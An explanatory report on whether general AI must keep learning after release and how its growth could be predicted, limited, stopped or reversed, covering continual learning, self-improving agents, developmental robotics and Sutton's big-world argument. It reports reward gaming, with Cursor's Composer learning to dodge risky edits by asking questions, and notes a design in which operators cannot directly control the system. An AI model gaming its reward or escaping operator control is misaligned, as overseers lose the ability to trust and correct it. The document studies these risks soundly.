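# Whether Advanced AI Must Develop Itself, and Whether Its Growth in Capability Can Be Controlled

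## What it means for an AI system to develop itself

An AI system develops itself when it drives the growth of its own abilities. It may learn from experience while people use it, choose what to learn next, change how it learns, or build the system that replaces it. But developers have mostly trained a model, tested it and released it in a form that stays the same until they train a new one. Some researchers hold that this method cannot produce general intelligence, the ability to handle the open-ended range of tasks that people can. They think such an intelligence has to grow through its own learning, as a child's mind does. If they are right, developers may have to release systems whose later abilities nobody chose or tested.

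### Training and release

Most current AI models are neural networks: layers of simple processing units with connections between them. Each connection has a strength, a number that researchers call a weight, and the weights together store what the network has learned. Training adjusts these numbers. The network produces an output for some example, a formula scores how far that output lies from the desired one, and an algorithm works out how the error would change if each weight rose slightly. The resulting list of slopes is the gradient. Every weight then moves a small step in the direction that lowers the error:

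new weights = old weights − step size × gradient of the error

A network with a single weight, which multiplies its input, shows the arithmetic. Suppose the input is 2, the right answer is 6 and the weight starts at 2. The output is 4, and the squared error is also 4. The slope of the error with respect to the weight is −8, so a step size of 0.05 raises the weight by 0.4, to 2.4. The output rises to 4.8 and the squared error falls to 1.44. Real training repeats this step many times over billions of weights. Nothing in the formula preserves what earlier steps achieved, so training on new material can erase old abilities.

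The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of general-purpose AI and its risks, describes the usual stages of AI development. In pretraining, developers feed the network billions or trillions of pieces of text, images or audio, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, they refine the model by training it further on selected examples and by using reinforcement learning, which rewards wanted outputs and penalises unwanted ones. They alternate between post-training and testing until the model meets their specification. They then build the model into a system by adding an interface, web access, filters and other software. GPT-5, for example, is a model, and ChatGPT is a system. Finally, they deploy the system, or put it into use, which they may do inside the company as well as outside it.

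A frozen model is one whose weights do not change during deployment. Freezing a model has a large practical advantage for safety. In *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues (2026) point out that the usual tests rely on it. If the same query draws on the same distribution of possible answers for every user on every day, then a test result for the released version holds for the version everybody uses. Developers do update their products, but they decide when to release each new version and can test it first. The disadvantage is that a frozen model can fall out of date. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (January 2026) notes that most AI systems remain static after deployment even though the world keeps changing.

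### Where a lesson can be kept

However, a system's behaviour can change even when its weights do not. Pacchiardi and colleagues model a deployed system's answer as depending on both the query and the system's internal state. They distinguish three levels of continual learning, according to which part of that state can change with experience: the contents of the current session, a store that outlasts the session, or the system's parameters, chiefly its weights. They call a system "frozen" only if it has none of these mechanisms. This report uses the word to describe the weights alone, so a frozen model can be part of a system that learns.

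Suppose a coding assistant joins a software team that records errors through its own small logging library. The assistant has no way to find this out, so it writes a function that prints errors to the screen, and a programmer corrects it.

Within the session, the correction becomes part of the context window, the text that the model processes before each reply, so the next function it writes uses the library. Researchers call this in-context learning, and it doesn't change the model's weights. The correction is lost when the programmer closes the session, and the next morning the assistant prints its errors again.

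With stored memory, the assistant writes the rule into a notes file and the system loads that file at the start of later sessions. The lesson now survives the night, and colleagues who share the file get the benefit of it. Anyone on the team can also open the file, see what the assistant has recorded and strike out a line that is wrong. Chatbot memory features work on this principle, as do the "skill" files that some agents keep. (An agent is a system that pursues a task over many steps, using tools as it goes.)

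If the lesson goes into the weights, the correction is used as training data. After a number of training steps like the one above, the assistant uses the team's library by default and no longer needs a note. But this also means the change can't be undone by deleting a line from a note. It is spread across weights that are also used for other tasks, so it may affect behaviour unrelated to logging. Pacchiardi and colleagues also place changes to an agent's architecture at this level.

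Learning within a session and through stored memory is already common in commercial products. Learning by updating a model's weights during deployment is mostly a research subject, though Cursor, which sells an AI code editor, comes close to it. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company retrains its coding model, Composer, on real use. Cursor gathers billions of tokens (the fragments of text that models process) from users' sessions, converts users' reactions into rewards, computes new weights, tests the updated model and releases it if the results are good. The cycle takes about five hours. In a comparison on live traffic, edits that persisted in users' code rose by 2.28% and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

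Whether this counts as continual learning is debatable. Pacchiardi and colleagues exclude new versions from a provider and one-off retraining that a user starts, because they are interested in learning that is continuous and autonomous. Composer's updates are nearly continuous, but Cursor runs them, and each must pass a test before release. The updates also pool the experience of all users, so one team's logging rule would have little effect. Cursor is looking into versions for particular organisations.

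A system can have a mechanism for learning and still learn poorly. A notes file, for example, is only as useful as the system's judgement in writing and consulting it. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze et al., 2026) tests whether systems improve over a sequence of related tasks, and measures what they gain from experience separately from what they could do at the outset. Leading models often overfitted to what they had just seen or failed to reuse knowledge from one task in the next. Systems with dedicated memory management did worse than plain in-context learning.

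### Four senses of "develops itself"

The most modest sense of self-development is learning from experience in use, as the coding assistant does, and this already happens. The literature uses much the same terms for three other senses, which differ considerably in how much of the process the machine carries out itself.

A system may develop itself by choosing what to learn. In ordinary training people pick the examples, whereas a child can decide to work on one puzzle and ignore another. Some research systems do something comparable. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) cites Absolute Zero, which generates its own reasoning tasks and checks the answers by running code, and R-Zero, which alternates between training a "challenger" that produces tasks and a "solver" that attempts them. But this mostly happens in training before release, and the choice of task is narrower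 than a child's because people built the rules that turn a solved task into a change of weights.

Changing those rules is a further step. Liu and colleagues write one round of improvement as

X(k+1) = I(k)[X(k); Φ(k)]

where X is the thing under improvement at round k, Φ is the feedback and I is the "improver", the mechanism that proposes, tests and applies changes. A system can raise X for many rounds while I stays exactly as its designers left it. Only when the improver itself changes does the system alter its own learning machinery, and only if the new improver is better at producing further improvements is there recursive self-improvement in the full sense. *Vision in the Era of Agents* (2026) draws the line in the same place, between a fixed updater and one that experience revises. One case that qualifies is a system that retrains the evaluator whose scores guide its next update.

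Early forms of this exist as well, chiefly in the software around the model. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, is an agent that rewrites its own code. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) sorts such changes by depth, from adding a tool or revising a skill, to reorganising the code that governs how the agent works, to changing the model's weights. But *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveyed 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 and found that nearly all of them studied improvement against a fixed outside standard, with people auditing the outcome. Systems that revise their own standard of "better" without human review were rare. The survey acknowledges that work inside the leading companies is visible only as far as the companies publish it.

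In the remaining sense, a system develops itself by building its successor. The system itself may stay unchanged while it writes the code, runs the experiments and trains the model that will replace it. Parts of this already happen. HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor* reports figures from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, showing that by May 2026 Claude had written more than 80% of the code that went into the company's codebase, compared with a low single-digit share before February 2025. In the same month, people largely chose the research problems, according to Chen and colleagues' summary of the company's account. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives the date for the stage at which agents build and train models as "20XX?".

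The share of code a system writes is a poor measure of how much of the research it does. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the company judged its research to be significantly faster because of AI, but not yet twice as fast. An AI system can evidently write most of the code without doing most of the work that limits the pace of research.

### What controlling growth could mean

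Like "self-development", "control" can mean different things, and arguments about whether growth can be controlled often depend on which of four meanings the speaker has in mind.

One is predicting what a system will be able and inclined to do after given experiences. Pacchiardi and colleagues ask for these predictions to be calibrated, so that outcomes given a 10% chance happen about a tenth of the time. They also want evaluators to track how a system changes over time instead of examining it at a single point.

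A developer may also limit growth without being able to predict it in detail. For instance, a bounded update keeps the weights within a set distance of a version that has passed its tests. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest gates that keep a system from accumulating more experience than forecasts can reliably cover. Cursor's tests are a cruder limit that blocks any candidate that does noticeably worse. Such testing works for one shared model with a new version every few hours, but it would be much harder for a million assistants, each learning separately from its own user.

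Stopping the growth means switching off the system's learning, whether or not the system itself keeps running. This requires no theory of where the growth was heading, but a person or a monitoring system has to detect when to stop it.

Reversing means returning to an earlier state, and how hard that is depends on where the lesson is stored. The programmer can undo a bad lesson by closing the session or deleting a line from the notes. If the weights have changed, the dependable method is to restore a saved copy, which also erases every good lesson the weights have absorbed since the copy was made. None of these methods undoes what the system did in the meantime. If the assistant learned a careless habit in March and the team shipped its code in April, restoring the February weights does not fix the product.

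In practice, a company might be able to stop and restore a system at will and still have no idea what another month of learning would produce.

### Capability and propensity

We also need to separate the capabilities an AI system develops from its propensities. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a capability as what a system can do and a propensity as what it tends to do. For example, two assistants may be equally able to find security holes in software, but one tends to report them while the other tends to exploit them.

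Capabilities and propensities need to be measured differently. More of a capability is better for the task, and the chance of success rises as ability exceeds difficulty. A propensity usually helps only within a range. A coding assistant that never asks what the programmer meant will fail at some jobs, and so will one that asks about everything. Romero and colleagues therefore use a scale from −3 to +3 and give each test item a lower and an upper bound, between which the propensity leads to the right response. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) applied this approach to four propensities, including risk aversion and the habit of answering beyond one's knowledge. Systems with similar capabilities performed differently on tasks, in predictable ways, because their propensities differed.

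Regulators have begun to use the distinction too. According to a summary by the law firm BCLP, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists sources of serious risk that include capabilities, such as offensive cyber skill and the ability to evade human oversight, and tendencies, such as lawlessness and misalignment with human intent.

Learning during use can change what a system is able to do or what it tends to do. Jackson and colleagues report that Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because the reward formula did not penalise it for code it hadn't written. The company noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the formula; otherwise, the rate of editing would have dropped steeply. Composer had become less inclined to edit, but there is no sign that it had become worse at editing, so a test of skill alone could have missed the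 change. Any limit on growth therefore has to specify whether it applies to abilities or tendencies, since a system's tendencies can still drift when its abilities are capped.

### Two questions and their connection

Whether advanced AI has to develop itself determines how much it matters whether people can control the growth of a system that does. If frozen models, which people retrain and test from time to time, can reach the abilities developers want, then a developer can decline self-development without losing much, and the difficulty of controlling it becomes a reason to decline. It may also be that only some kinds of self-development are necessary. If advanced systems need to learn on the job but readable notes are enough, a developer could refuse changes to the weights and still be able to inspect and reverse most of what the system learns. But if the weights have to keep changing,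 or the system has to revise how it learns, then declining means giving up the abilities, and a developer who goes ahead has to control a system that is no longer the one it tested.

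## The argument from child development and brain plasticity

Human beings are the clearest example of general intelligence in nature, and each of them became intelligent by growing up. A newborn cannot talk or plan. It gains these abilities over years as experience changes its brain, and nobody has to know in advance what it will learn. Some researchers think a machine must grow up too, but their claims differ in strength. The modest claim is that growing an intelligence is easier than programming one. The strong claim is that an intelligence must keep growing for as long as people use it, and only this claim would force developers to release systems that keep changing.

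### Turing's child machine

The proposal is as old as AI research. Turing (1950) wanted a computer that could pass for a person in written conversation, and suggested writing a program that simulated a child's mind and then educating it. This was meant to be quicker than programming the computer entirely by hand. Turing doubted that the full program would need more than about a billion binary digits, and he could write about a thousand a day. At that rate, sixty people could finish it in fifty years if they discarded none of their work (60 × 50 × 365 × 1,000 is roughly 1.1 billion).

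Turing compared the child's brain to a new notebook, with little mechanism and many blank pages, so a programmer might be able to write it. The experimenter would teach one child machine, see how well it learned, and then try another. Turing likened this to evolution, with the machine's structure as the hereditary material, changes to the structure as mutations, and the experimenter's judgement as natural selection. He hoped it would be faster than evolution, because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can probably think of a mutation to fix it. Rewards and punishments carry so little information that they would be only part of the teaching, and the machine would also need to take instructions in some language.

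Turing also asked how learning could change a machine's rules if those rules fully describe how it will react. He answered that learning changes only lesser, temporary rules, while the rules that govern the machine as a whole stay the same. But he thought the teacher would often know very little about what was going on inside the machine, and could predict its behaviour only to some extent.

None of this makes development necessary. Turing recommended it because it saved labour, and he expected the schooling to end in something like an adult mind. His argument holds whether or not that mind keeps learning once people use it.

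### Machines that grow from a seed

Later researchers turned the proposal into working systems. *Towards Self-constructive Artificial Intelligence* (Corbacho, 2019) describes an early one, a 1991 program that Gary Drescher based on the psychologist Jean Piaget's account of how infants develop. The program learned what its actions led to and added new concepts to its vocabulary as it made discoveries. It reproduced several of the early steps by which, according to Piaget, infants come to understand that objects persist.

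Ten years later, *Autonomous Mental Development by Robots and Animals* (Weng, McClelland and colleagues, 2001) proposed an alternative to the usual way of developing robots. In the usual method, which the paper calls manual development, an engineer starts with a task, designs a representation of it and writes a program around that representation. Machine learning then only adjusts numbers within the representation. In autonomous development, the engineer designs a body and a general developmental program without knowing which tasks the robot will face. The robot starts running the program at "birth", and people raise it. It has to learn skills in order, so it can't learn to write until it has learned to hold a pen. One early robot, SAIL, could find its way along corridors after a person had pushed it through similar ones, and its minder used "good" and "bad" buttons to encourage or discourage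 its behaviour.

Weng and colleagues' most striking biological evidence came from ferrets. When experimenters routed the nerves from a young ferret's eyes into the pathway for hearing, the auditory cortex gradually developed a representation normally found in the visual cortex, and the animals learned to perform visual tasks with it. They took this to mean that the same developmental principles work for sight and sound. If a few principles can produce many abilities, it may be simpler to program the principles than each ability.

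Kristinn Thórisson, a computer scientist at Reykjavik University, came to a similar view through engineering. *From Constructionist to Constructivist A.I.* (Thórisson, 2009) drew on a decade of building AI systems out of hand-written modules, sometimes more than 80 of them. Each module expected particular kinds of data from the others, so the system could not reorganise itself. Functions such as attention were especially hard to add because they must reach every part of the system. Better methods brought at best a linear improvement, while problems from unforeseen interactions between modules grew exponentially. Thórisson concluded that people could not build general intelligence by hand. The architecture would have to generate its own code and largely manage its own growth, an approach Thórisson called constructivist AI. Thórisson described the claim about complexity as an operating assumption.

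*Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues, 2013) describes AERA, a system built on these lines. AERA starts from a "seed", a small amount of code written by people, and learns from experience many tiny models that each link a cause to an effect. Suppose one model links a push to the movement of a cup. If AERA observes the push, it predicts the movement, and if its goal is to move the cup, it adopts the push as a subgoal. It eventually deletes models that keep predicting badly. A prototype learned to hold real-time conversations with people by observing them. Thórisson told the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) that a self-constructive system might pass through cognitive stages as it develops.

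AERA's designers, Nivel and colleagues, limited this growth by barring the system from rewriting the part that manages its motivations, because it might otherwise break their constraints. But they also defined autonomy so that no outside operator can control the system directly. It can take instructions, but it must evaluate them in light of what it already knows. Much of the control therefore depends on people getting the system's motivations right at the start.

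Nivel and colleagues state that biology did not inspire their work in any important sense, so the argument from complexity doesn't depend on the comparison with brains. But it is an argument against hand-written software, and nobody writes a neural network's weights by hand. A model can be far too complex for any team to program and still stop changing at release. According to a *Computer Weekly* summary by IIIM, an Icelandic research institute, Thórisson also objects that deep neural networks cannot reliably separate coincidental correlations from causal ones, and so cannot report when they are making things up. If that is right, developers need networks that learn something different, but not necessarily networks that keep learning after release.

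### How brains manage their own plasticity

Plasticity is the capacity of a brain or network to keep changing in response to experience. In brains, much of this change happens at synapses, the junctions through which one neuron affects another. Activity strengthens some synapses and weakens others, roughly as training raises and lowers the weights in an artificial network. Some synaptic changes are brief and others last, which lets an animal adapt quickly without losing what it knows.

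In *Bridging the Gap*, Amiri Golilarz, Penchala and Rahimi (2025) argue against current AI by contrasting the brain with frozen models. They point out that the rule for changing the weights is frozen too, and they hold that building larger models cannot fix this. They want networks that can revise their own learning rules while running and distinguish passing information from information worth keeping. Their description of current AI fits a bare model better than a coding assistant with a notes file, which retains some lessons.

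However, the brain's plasticity changes with age. *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* (Dupoux, LeCun and Malik, 2026) collects evidence that animals regulate when they learn and what they learn from. Particular parts of the brain are highly plastic during critical periods and less so afterwards. At six months, infants can tell monkey faces apart as well as human ones, but by nine months they have specialised in human faces and become much worse with monkey faces. Between six and twelve months, they get better at hearing the sounds of their native language and worse at hearing foreign ones.

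The brain learns differently during sleep, when it largely shuts off movement and incoming sensation and replays recent experiences, sometimes in new combinations. Researchers link this replay to lasting memory. Curiosity affects what information reaches the brain. Infants attend most to sequences of intermediate complexity, and so select their own learning material by difficulty.

Critical periods are hard to reconcile with the strong version of the developmental argument, because brains lose plasticity on a schedule and become more skilled as they do. Some plasticity lasts, though, and Weng and colleagues cite work on monkeys whose brains kept adjusting to the pattern of signals from their fingers throughout adulthood. The biology suggests much change early in life and more selective change later, which is a poor match for both a frozen model and one that rewrites itself endlessly.

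### Systems A, B and M

Dupoux and colleagues base a machine design on this biology. They complain that engineers do much of current AI's learning for it by selecting the data, choosing a training method for each stage and deciding when to move to the next. Their proposed machine would make these decisions itself, using two ways of learning and a controller.

System A learns by observing. It splits each piece of data into an input and a target, and adjusts its parameters θ to predict the target:

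θ* = the θ that minimises E[error(f(x_input; θ), x_target)]

Here f is the network's prediction and E is the average over the data. Pretraining a language model to predict the next word is this kind of learning. System A handles large amounts of data well and can discover abstract categories, but it cannot choose what data to seek next. It also struggles to tell causes from correlations, because it learns only from observation.

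System B learns by acting, as a child does when learning to walk. It looks for a policy π, a rule for choosing an action a in each situation s, that collects as much reward r as possible over time:

J(π) = E[sum over t of γ^t × r(s_t, a_t)]

The discount γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ at 0.9, a reward of 1 ten steps from now counts as about 0.35. System B can find solutions that nobody demonstrated, but it needs many attempts and a well-specified reward.

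Learning by observation and learning by action can each make up for some of the other's weaknesses. By observing, the machine builds a model of the world, so it can plan an action instead of trying everything. The model's prediction errors can also serve as a reward for exploring. The machine gets better data by acting, for example when it turns its head or picks up an object to see what is behind it.

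System M, the controller, selects which kind of learning runs and when. It receives a few summary signals, such as uncertainty, prediction error, a low battery or the sight of a face, and doesn't process images or movements itself. It uses these signals to open or close the connections between System A, System B and a memory of past episodes. Suppose a household robot comes across a new toy. While uncertainty is high, System M might let System B press buttons at random and let System A learn from the results. When a person picks up the toy and looks at the robot, System M switches the robot to watching. At night, System M disconnects the cameras and motors and trains both learning systems on episodes from memory.

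Dupoux and colleagues propose that System M itself stay the same throughout the robot's life, as a fixed table that specifies when to explore, plan or act. They concede that this may seem extreme, since people learn new ways of learning at school, but they argue that a fixed controller can still support learning through communication and imagination.

The controller has to come from somewhere, and here the design copies evolution. A set of parameters φ plays the part of a genome. It specifies System M and the starting states of Systems A and B. Optimisation then runs at two levels, one inside the other:

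within a life: A(i+1), B(i+1) = Update(M, A(i), B(i), environment)

across lives: choose the φ that minimises F(A(0)…A(K), B(0)…B(K))

F is the fitness function, which scores a whole life of K updates, with lower scores being better. Optimizing it takes a lot of computation because an entire life supplies only one data point for the outer level. Dupoux and colleagues estimate that it would take millions of simulated lives, each with millions of data points, or at least a trillion data points in total. In March 2026 they thought fully autonomous learners of broad scope were probably decades away.

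Developers keep some control even in this design, which leaves so much of learning to the machine. People write the fitness function and build the environments, the only hand-made parts of the system. In the terms of the previous section, the "improver", System M, stays fixed during the system's life while what it improves changes. A developer could therefore examine System M before release and know that the same controller would still be running a year later. Dupoux and colleagues suggest auditing System M and being able to intervene in it or constrain it.

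But this gives developers only loose control. A fixed System M determines how the robot learns, but what it learns still depends on its experiences. The fitness function also shapes behavior only indirectly. Evolution selected animals for reproduction, yet they follow substitute drives such as play and exploration, which can lead to addiction or self-harm when they don't suit the environment. Dupoux and colleagues warn that artificial learners with similar internal signals may fail in similar ways. A developer who discovers such a failure can rewrite the fitness function, but would then have to run the simulated lives again.

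### Open-ended discovery and the eager student

Some arguments rely less on the brain and more on what a superhuman intelligence would have to do. In *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024) reason that people and societies accumulate knowledge through open-ended invention, so a system that outdoes every human at a wide range of tasks must be capable of it too. They doubt that training on ever larger fixed datasets will produce this ability, and argue that the system will eventually have to create and test its own explanations and learn which data to learn from.

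They define open-endedness from the point of view of an observer, who watches a system produce a series of artifacts, such as designs or strategies, and tries to predict later ones. Let ℓ(t,T) be the observer's error in predicting artifact T after studying the series up to time t. The system is novel if, for every t and every later T, there is a still later T′ for which

E[ℓ(t,T′)] > E[ℓ(t,T)]

An observer who stops studying at t will thus keep meeting artifacts that are harder to predict. The system is learnable if more study always helps, so that for any t′ between t and T

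E[ℓ(t′,T)] < E[ℓ(t,T)]

An open-ended system is both novel and learnable. A television that shows random static stops being novel once the viewer has learned the statistics of the static. If somebody keeps switching it to unrelated random patterns, it may stay novel, but it isn't learnable, because earlier patterns don't help the viewer predict the next one.

AlphaGo, which beat the best human Go players, meets the definition. As it trained by playing against itself, it kept producing strategies that surprised experts, who improved by studying them. AdA, an agent that learned to solve tasks in a simulated 3D world with 25 billion task variants, meets it for about a month of training, after which the novelty levels off. Neither system is general, and Hughes and colleagues judged that the general models of 2024 were not open-ended.

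The definition rules out a model that draws all its artifacts from one unchanging distribution. An observer who stopped studying at time t would have the same expected error on every later artifact, so the condition for novelty would fail. The effects of earlier work must therefore carry forward, but this doesn't require changing the model's weights. One of Hughes and colleagues' own examples, FunSearch, discovered new results in pure mathematics with a frozen language model by storing its best attempts for the model to build on. In AlphaGo's case, the surprising series consisted of successive versions from training, and its developers could stop at any version and use it unchanged. There is a good case that superhuman discovery needs some ongoing process, but that process could be a laboratory retraining its models, while the copies that customers use don't learn at all.

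Open-endedness also makes a system harder to control. Like the observer who stops studying, a developer who tests such a system once and then stops monitoring it will eventually face outputs that the test gave little help in predicting. Continued monitoring does improve the predictions, by the definition of learnability. *Safety is Essential for Responsible Open-Ended Systems* (2025) lists alignment, predictability and control among the difficulties with such systems.

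Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and later founded Safe Superintelligence, argues more directly for learning in deployment. In a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he said that a human being is not an "artificial general intelligence" in the sense of a mind that can already do everything. People have a foundation of skills but lack a huge amount of knowledge, and they rely on continual learning to acquire it. He suggested that a superintelligence might likewise resemble an eager 15-year-old, a great student who knows little yet and could be sent off to become a programmer or a doctor. Deployment would include a period of trial and error, and Sutskever imagined a gradual release. Patel added that copies in different jobs could pool what they learned, which people cannot do, until a single model could do every job in the economy.

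If so, safety testers would examine the student, but the public would mostly deal with the doctor. But a company could train the student in a simulated hospital before release, then freeze the resulting doctor, test it and sell copies. Lippi, Mariani and colleagues (2021), in *Individual and Collective Autonomous Development*, recommend something similar for systems that manage traffic or energy in cities. Such a system can't experiment freely on a city where people already live, so they suggest that it develop in a simulator first. How well this works depends on how much of the job the simulator can capture.

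### What the human case can establish

The human brain shows that development can produce general intelligence. Showing that development is necessary would require a reason why every other route would fail. An important reason animals develop is that a genome is too small to list every connection in a large brain, and machines don't have this limit. The human genome has about three billion letters, or six billion bits of information, while the brain has on the order of a hundred trillion connections. A list with even one bit per connection would be more than ten thousand times as long as the genome. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, calls this limit the "genomic bottleneck". Each animal has to build its brain from compressed instructions because it can't inherit its parents' finished connections. A company can copy every weight of a finished network exactly, so even if the first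 model had to develop, its copies would not.

Zador also argues that most animal behaviour comes from the genome and not from clever learning. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, give as examples a spider that can build a web soon after birth and a monkey that fears snakes. Animals start life with highly structured wiring, which lets them learn very quickly. This is hard to reconcile with Turing's comparison of a child's brain to a notebook of blank pages. Dupoux and colleagues accept that starting structure matters, and their outer level is partly there to supply it.

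If evolution contributes to the result, it is unclear what an AI model's training corresponds to. If training corresponds to evolution alone, a newly released model is like a newborn, and freezing it prevents its development from starting. If training also covers childhood and school, the model is more like an adult. The analogy provides no way to choose between these readings, although they lead to very different views of what is lost by freezing a model.

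Inheritance can't fully explain how well people learn, however. Sutskever grants that evolution may have given people excellent vision and movement, which would help explain how a teenager learns to drive in about ten hours. But people also learn mathematics and programming well, and these are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone. Sutskever infers that people have a better way of learning. This is reasonable, and it is a strong reason to look for better learning algorithms. But a developer could use such an algorithm before release as well as after it.

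Even if an intelligence has to be produced by development, it may not need to keep developing afterwards. Henry Molaison lost the ability to form most new lasting memories after brain surgery in 1953. He could still reason and hold a conversation, and his scores on intelligence tests remained normal, but he could not live independently. He could also still learn in some ways, such as improving at a drawing task with practice, so his case doesn't show what an entirely fixed brain would be like. But it suggests that much of what development has built can survive when a large part of further learning stops, and that the damage appears mainly when the person has to keep up with new events.

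That points to a better reason for continued learning than the resemblance to a child. Lippi and colleagues describe development as a process that never ends, because conditions change, as do a system's sensors and possible actions. One of their examples is a four-legged robot that damages a leg at work and has to learn to walk on three. Its designers could prepare it for a lost leg, but they could hardly prepare it for every accident. The reinforcement-learning researcher Richard Sutton makes a general version of this argument, based on the size of the world, that would apply equally to a mind that never had a childhood.

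## The argument from a world too large to learn in advance

In Sutton's version, anything that learns is far smaller than the world it learns about, so it can store only an approximation of that world, which will be wrong somewhere. Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed published this idea in 2024 as the "big world hypothesis". Lecture slides from the University of Edinburgh quote their definition, which says that in many decision problems "the agent is orders of magnitude smaller than the environment". In this literature, an agent is anything that observes and acts, such as a squirrel or a program.

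In Sequoia Capital's 2026 interview *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton called the hypothesis obvious, because the world contains many other agents. Javed added that the two largest systems in the world could not model each other, since they would be equally complex. Larger computers therefore don't remove the difficulty, because they are part of the world too. *Embedded Agency* (2019) had made a similar point about any agent inside its environment. Standard Bayesian reasoning begins with a list of possible worlds and rules out those the evidence contradicts, but such an agent cannot store even one of these worlds in full detail.

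Being wrong about some things is not enough reason for a system to keep learning, because it could settle on the approximation that does best on average and accept its mistakes. Whether it would do better to keep revising that approximation depends on how the mistakes are spread over time.

### Tracking and converging

A learner converges if it works towards a single best answer and stays there. It tracks if it keeps adjusting to recent experience.

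Suppose a machine has to guess each bit, 0 or 1, in an endless stream that switches between two regimes. In one regime each bit is 1 with probability 0.9, and in the other with probability 0.1. At each step there is a 1% chance of a switch, so each regime lasts 100 steps on average. Over a long run both bits are equally common, so a machine that always guesses the same bit is right half the time.

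A machine that tracks can simply guess whatever bit came last. If the regime is still the same, the two bits match with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. If the regimes have just swapped, they match with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18. Overall, the machine is right with probability

0.99 × 0.82 + 0.01 × 0.18 = 0.8136

or about 81.4% of the time. But if the regime never changes, the constant guess wins, because copying the last bit also copies its accidents. Taking the majority of the last three bits reduces this problem:

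| Rule for guessing | Regimes swap | Regime never changes |
|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 50% | 90% |
| Copy the last bit | 81.4% | 82% |
| Majority of the last three bits | 86.3% | 87.8% |

The right speed of learning thus depends on how stable the world is, and different parts of it may need different speeds. *The Alberta Plan for AI Research* (2022), which Sutton co-wrote, proposes agents that learn slowly about whatever seems stable and faster when it starts to change.

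A developer could also keep the guess fixed during use and update it with each new release. Suppose each release has the regime right when it comes out. After k steps, its guess is right with probability 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.98^k. Averaged over the life of a release, this is 85.9% with a new release every 10 steps, 67.0% with one every 100 and 52.0% with one every 1,000. Releasing every 10 steps beats copying the last bit, but releasing every 1,000 is little better than a coin toss. So a changing world is a good reason to learn during use only if it changes faster than the developer can retrain.

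### When the rules of the world stay the same

Tracking can also help in a world whose rules never change, if the learner is too small to represent that world. *On the Role of Tracking in Stationary Environments* (Sutton, Koop and Silver, 2007) demonstrated this with two experiments, which *Investigating Experience* (Koop, 2008) describes in more detail.

In the first, an agent wanders at random among twenty positions, ten in a black region and ten in a white one. It sometimes looks at the colour around it, and has to predict what it will see. It cannot sense its position, and its whole memory is one number, w, which it converts into a probability of black:

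y = 1 / (1 + e^(−w))

After each look it corrects the number:

new w = old w + α × (s − y)

Here s is 1 for black and 0 for white, and α is the step size. A converging agent gradually shrinks α and ends up predicting black with probability one half, which is the correct long-run average. Its mean loss, which penalises confident mistakes most heavily, was 0.69. An agent that looked on 80% of steps and kept α large had a loss of only 0.10. When the agent looked on 20% of steps, the best loss was 0.45, because the last colour it had seen was more often out of date. Very large steps did worse than converging, because they made w so extreme that the agent needed many looks to bring it back. Koop points out that an agent with enough memory for a complete model could solve the task, so tracking is necessary because the agent's memory is small.

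The second experiment used Go on a 5 × 5 board. Both programs scored positions by adding up weights for small patterns of stones. The converging program learned its weights from 250,000 games against itself and then kept them fixed. The tracking program started every game with random weights and played 10,000 practice games from the current position before each move. The tracking program beat the converging one in 62.5% of games when the patterns covered single points and 86.5% when they went up to 3 × 3, and it used less than half the computing time. The converging program had learned that a stone in the centre is usually valuable, and it would play there even when only a corner move could win.

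This is weaker evidence for lifelong learning than it may seem. The tracking program discarded its weights after each game, so it accumulated nothing. Its advantage came from extra computation about the current position, which it could do only because it had the rules of Go. David Silver later combined permanent weights from training with temporary weights for the current game. Against the weakest level of GnuGo, an open-source program, his program won 5% of games with the permanent weights alone, 18% with the temporary weights alone, and 32% with both. The strongest player combined fixed general knowledge with temporary adaptation to the current game, much as a frozen model with a good working memory does.

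### Agents that are always too small

In experiments like these, researchers impose the memory limit artificially, so a critic could reply that developers should build a bigger agent. Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) try to answer this objection in *The World Is Bigger!* by treating the agent as a computation that runs inside its environment. They illustrate this with Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of cells that turn black or white according to their eight neighbours. A pattern of cells can act as a computer, but it occupies only part of the grid, so it is always smaller than the world around it.

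They also show that an agent in this setting does worse if it stops learning, but they show this for a particular goal, which they call interactivity. An agent scores well on it if its future behaviour is complex, meaning that only a long program could produce it from scratch, yet predictable from its past experience. In practice, they measure how much lower the agent's prediction errors are when it keeps learning than when it stops. An agent that has stopped learning can't score on this measure, so the result doesn't establish that an agent with an ordinary goal, such as diagnosing patients, must keep learning. Deep nonlinear networks, the usual kind, struggled to sustain interactivity, while deep linear networks, which can represent much less, improved as they grew.

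### The era of experience

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) apply this way of thinking to current AI. They make one argument about where a system's knowledge comes from and another about what happens to the system after release.

The argument about knowledge is that human writing is running out as a source of improvement, and that it can't contain discoveries nobody has made. An agent that acts and observes the results can generate new data, which improve as the agent does. One example is AlphaProof, a mathematics program that started with about 100,000 human proofs, generated a hundred million more by working with a proof checker, and reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. But AlphaProof gained this experience during training, as AlphaGo did, so learning from experience does not require learning after release.

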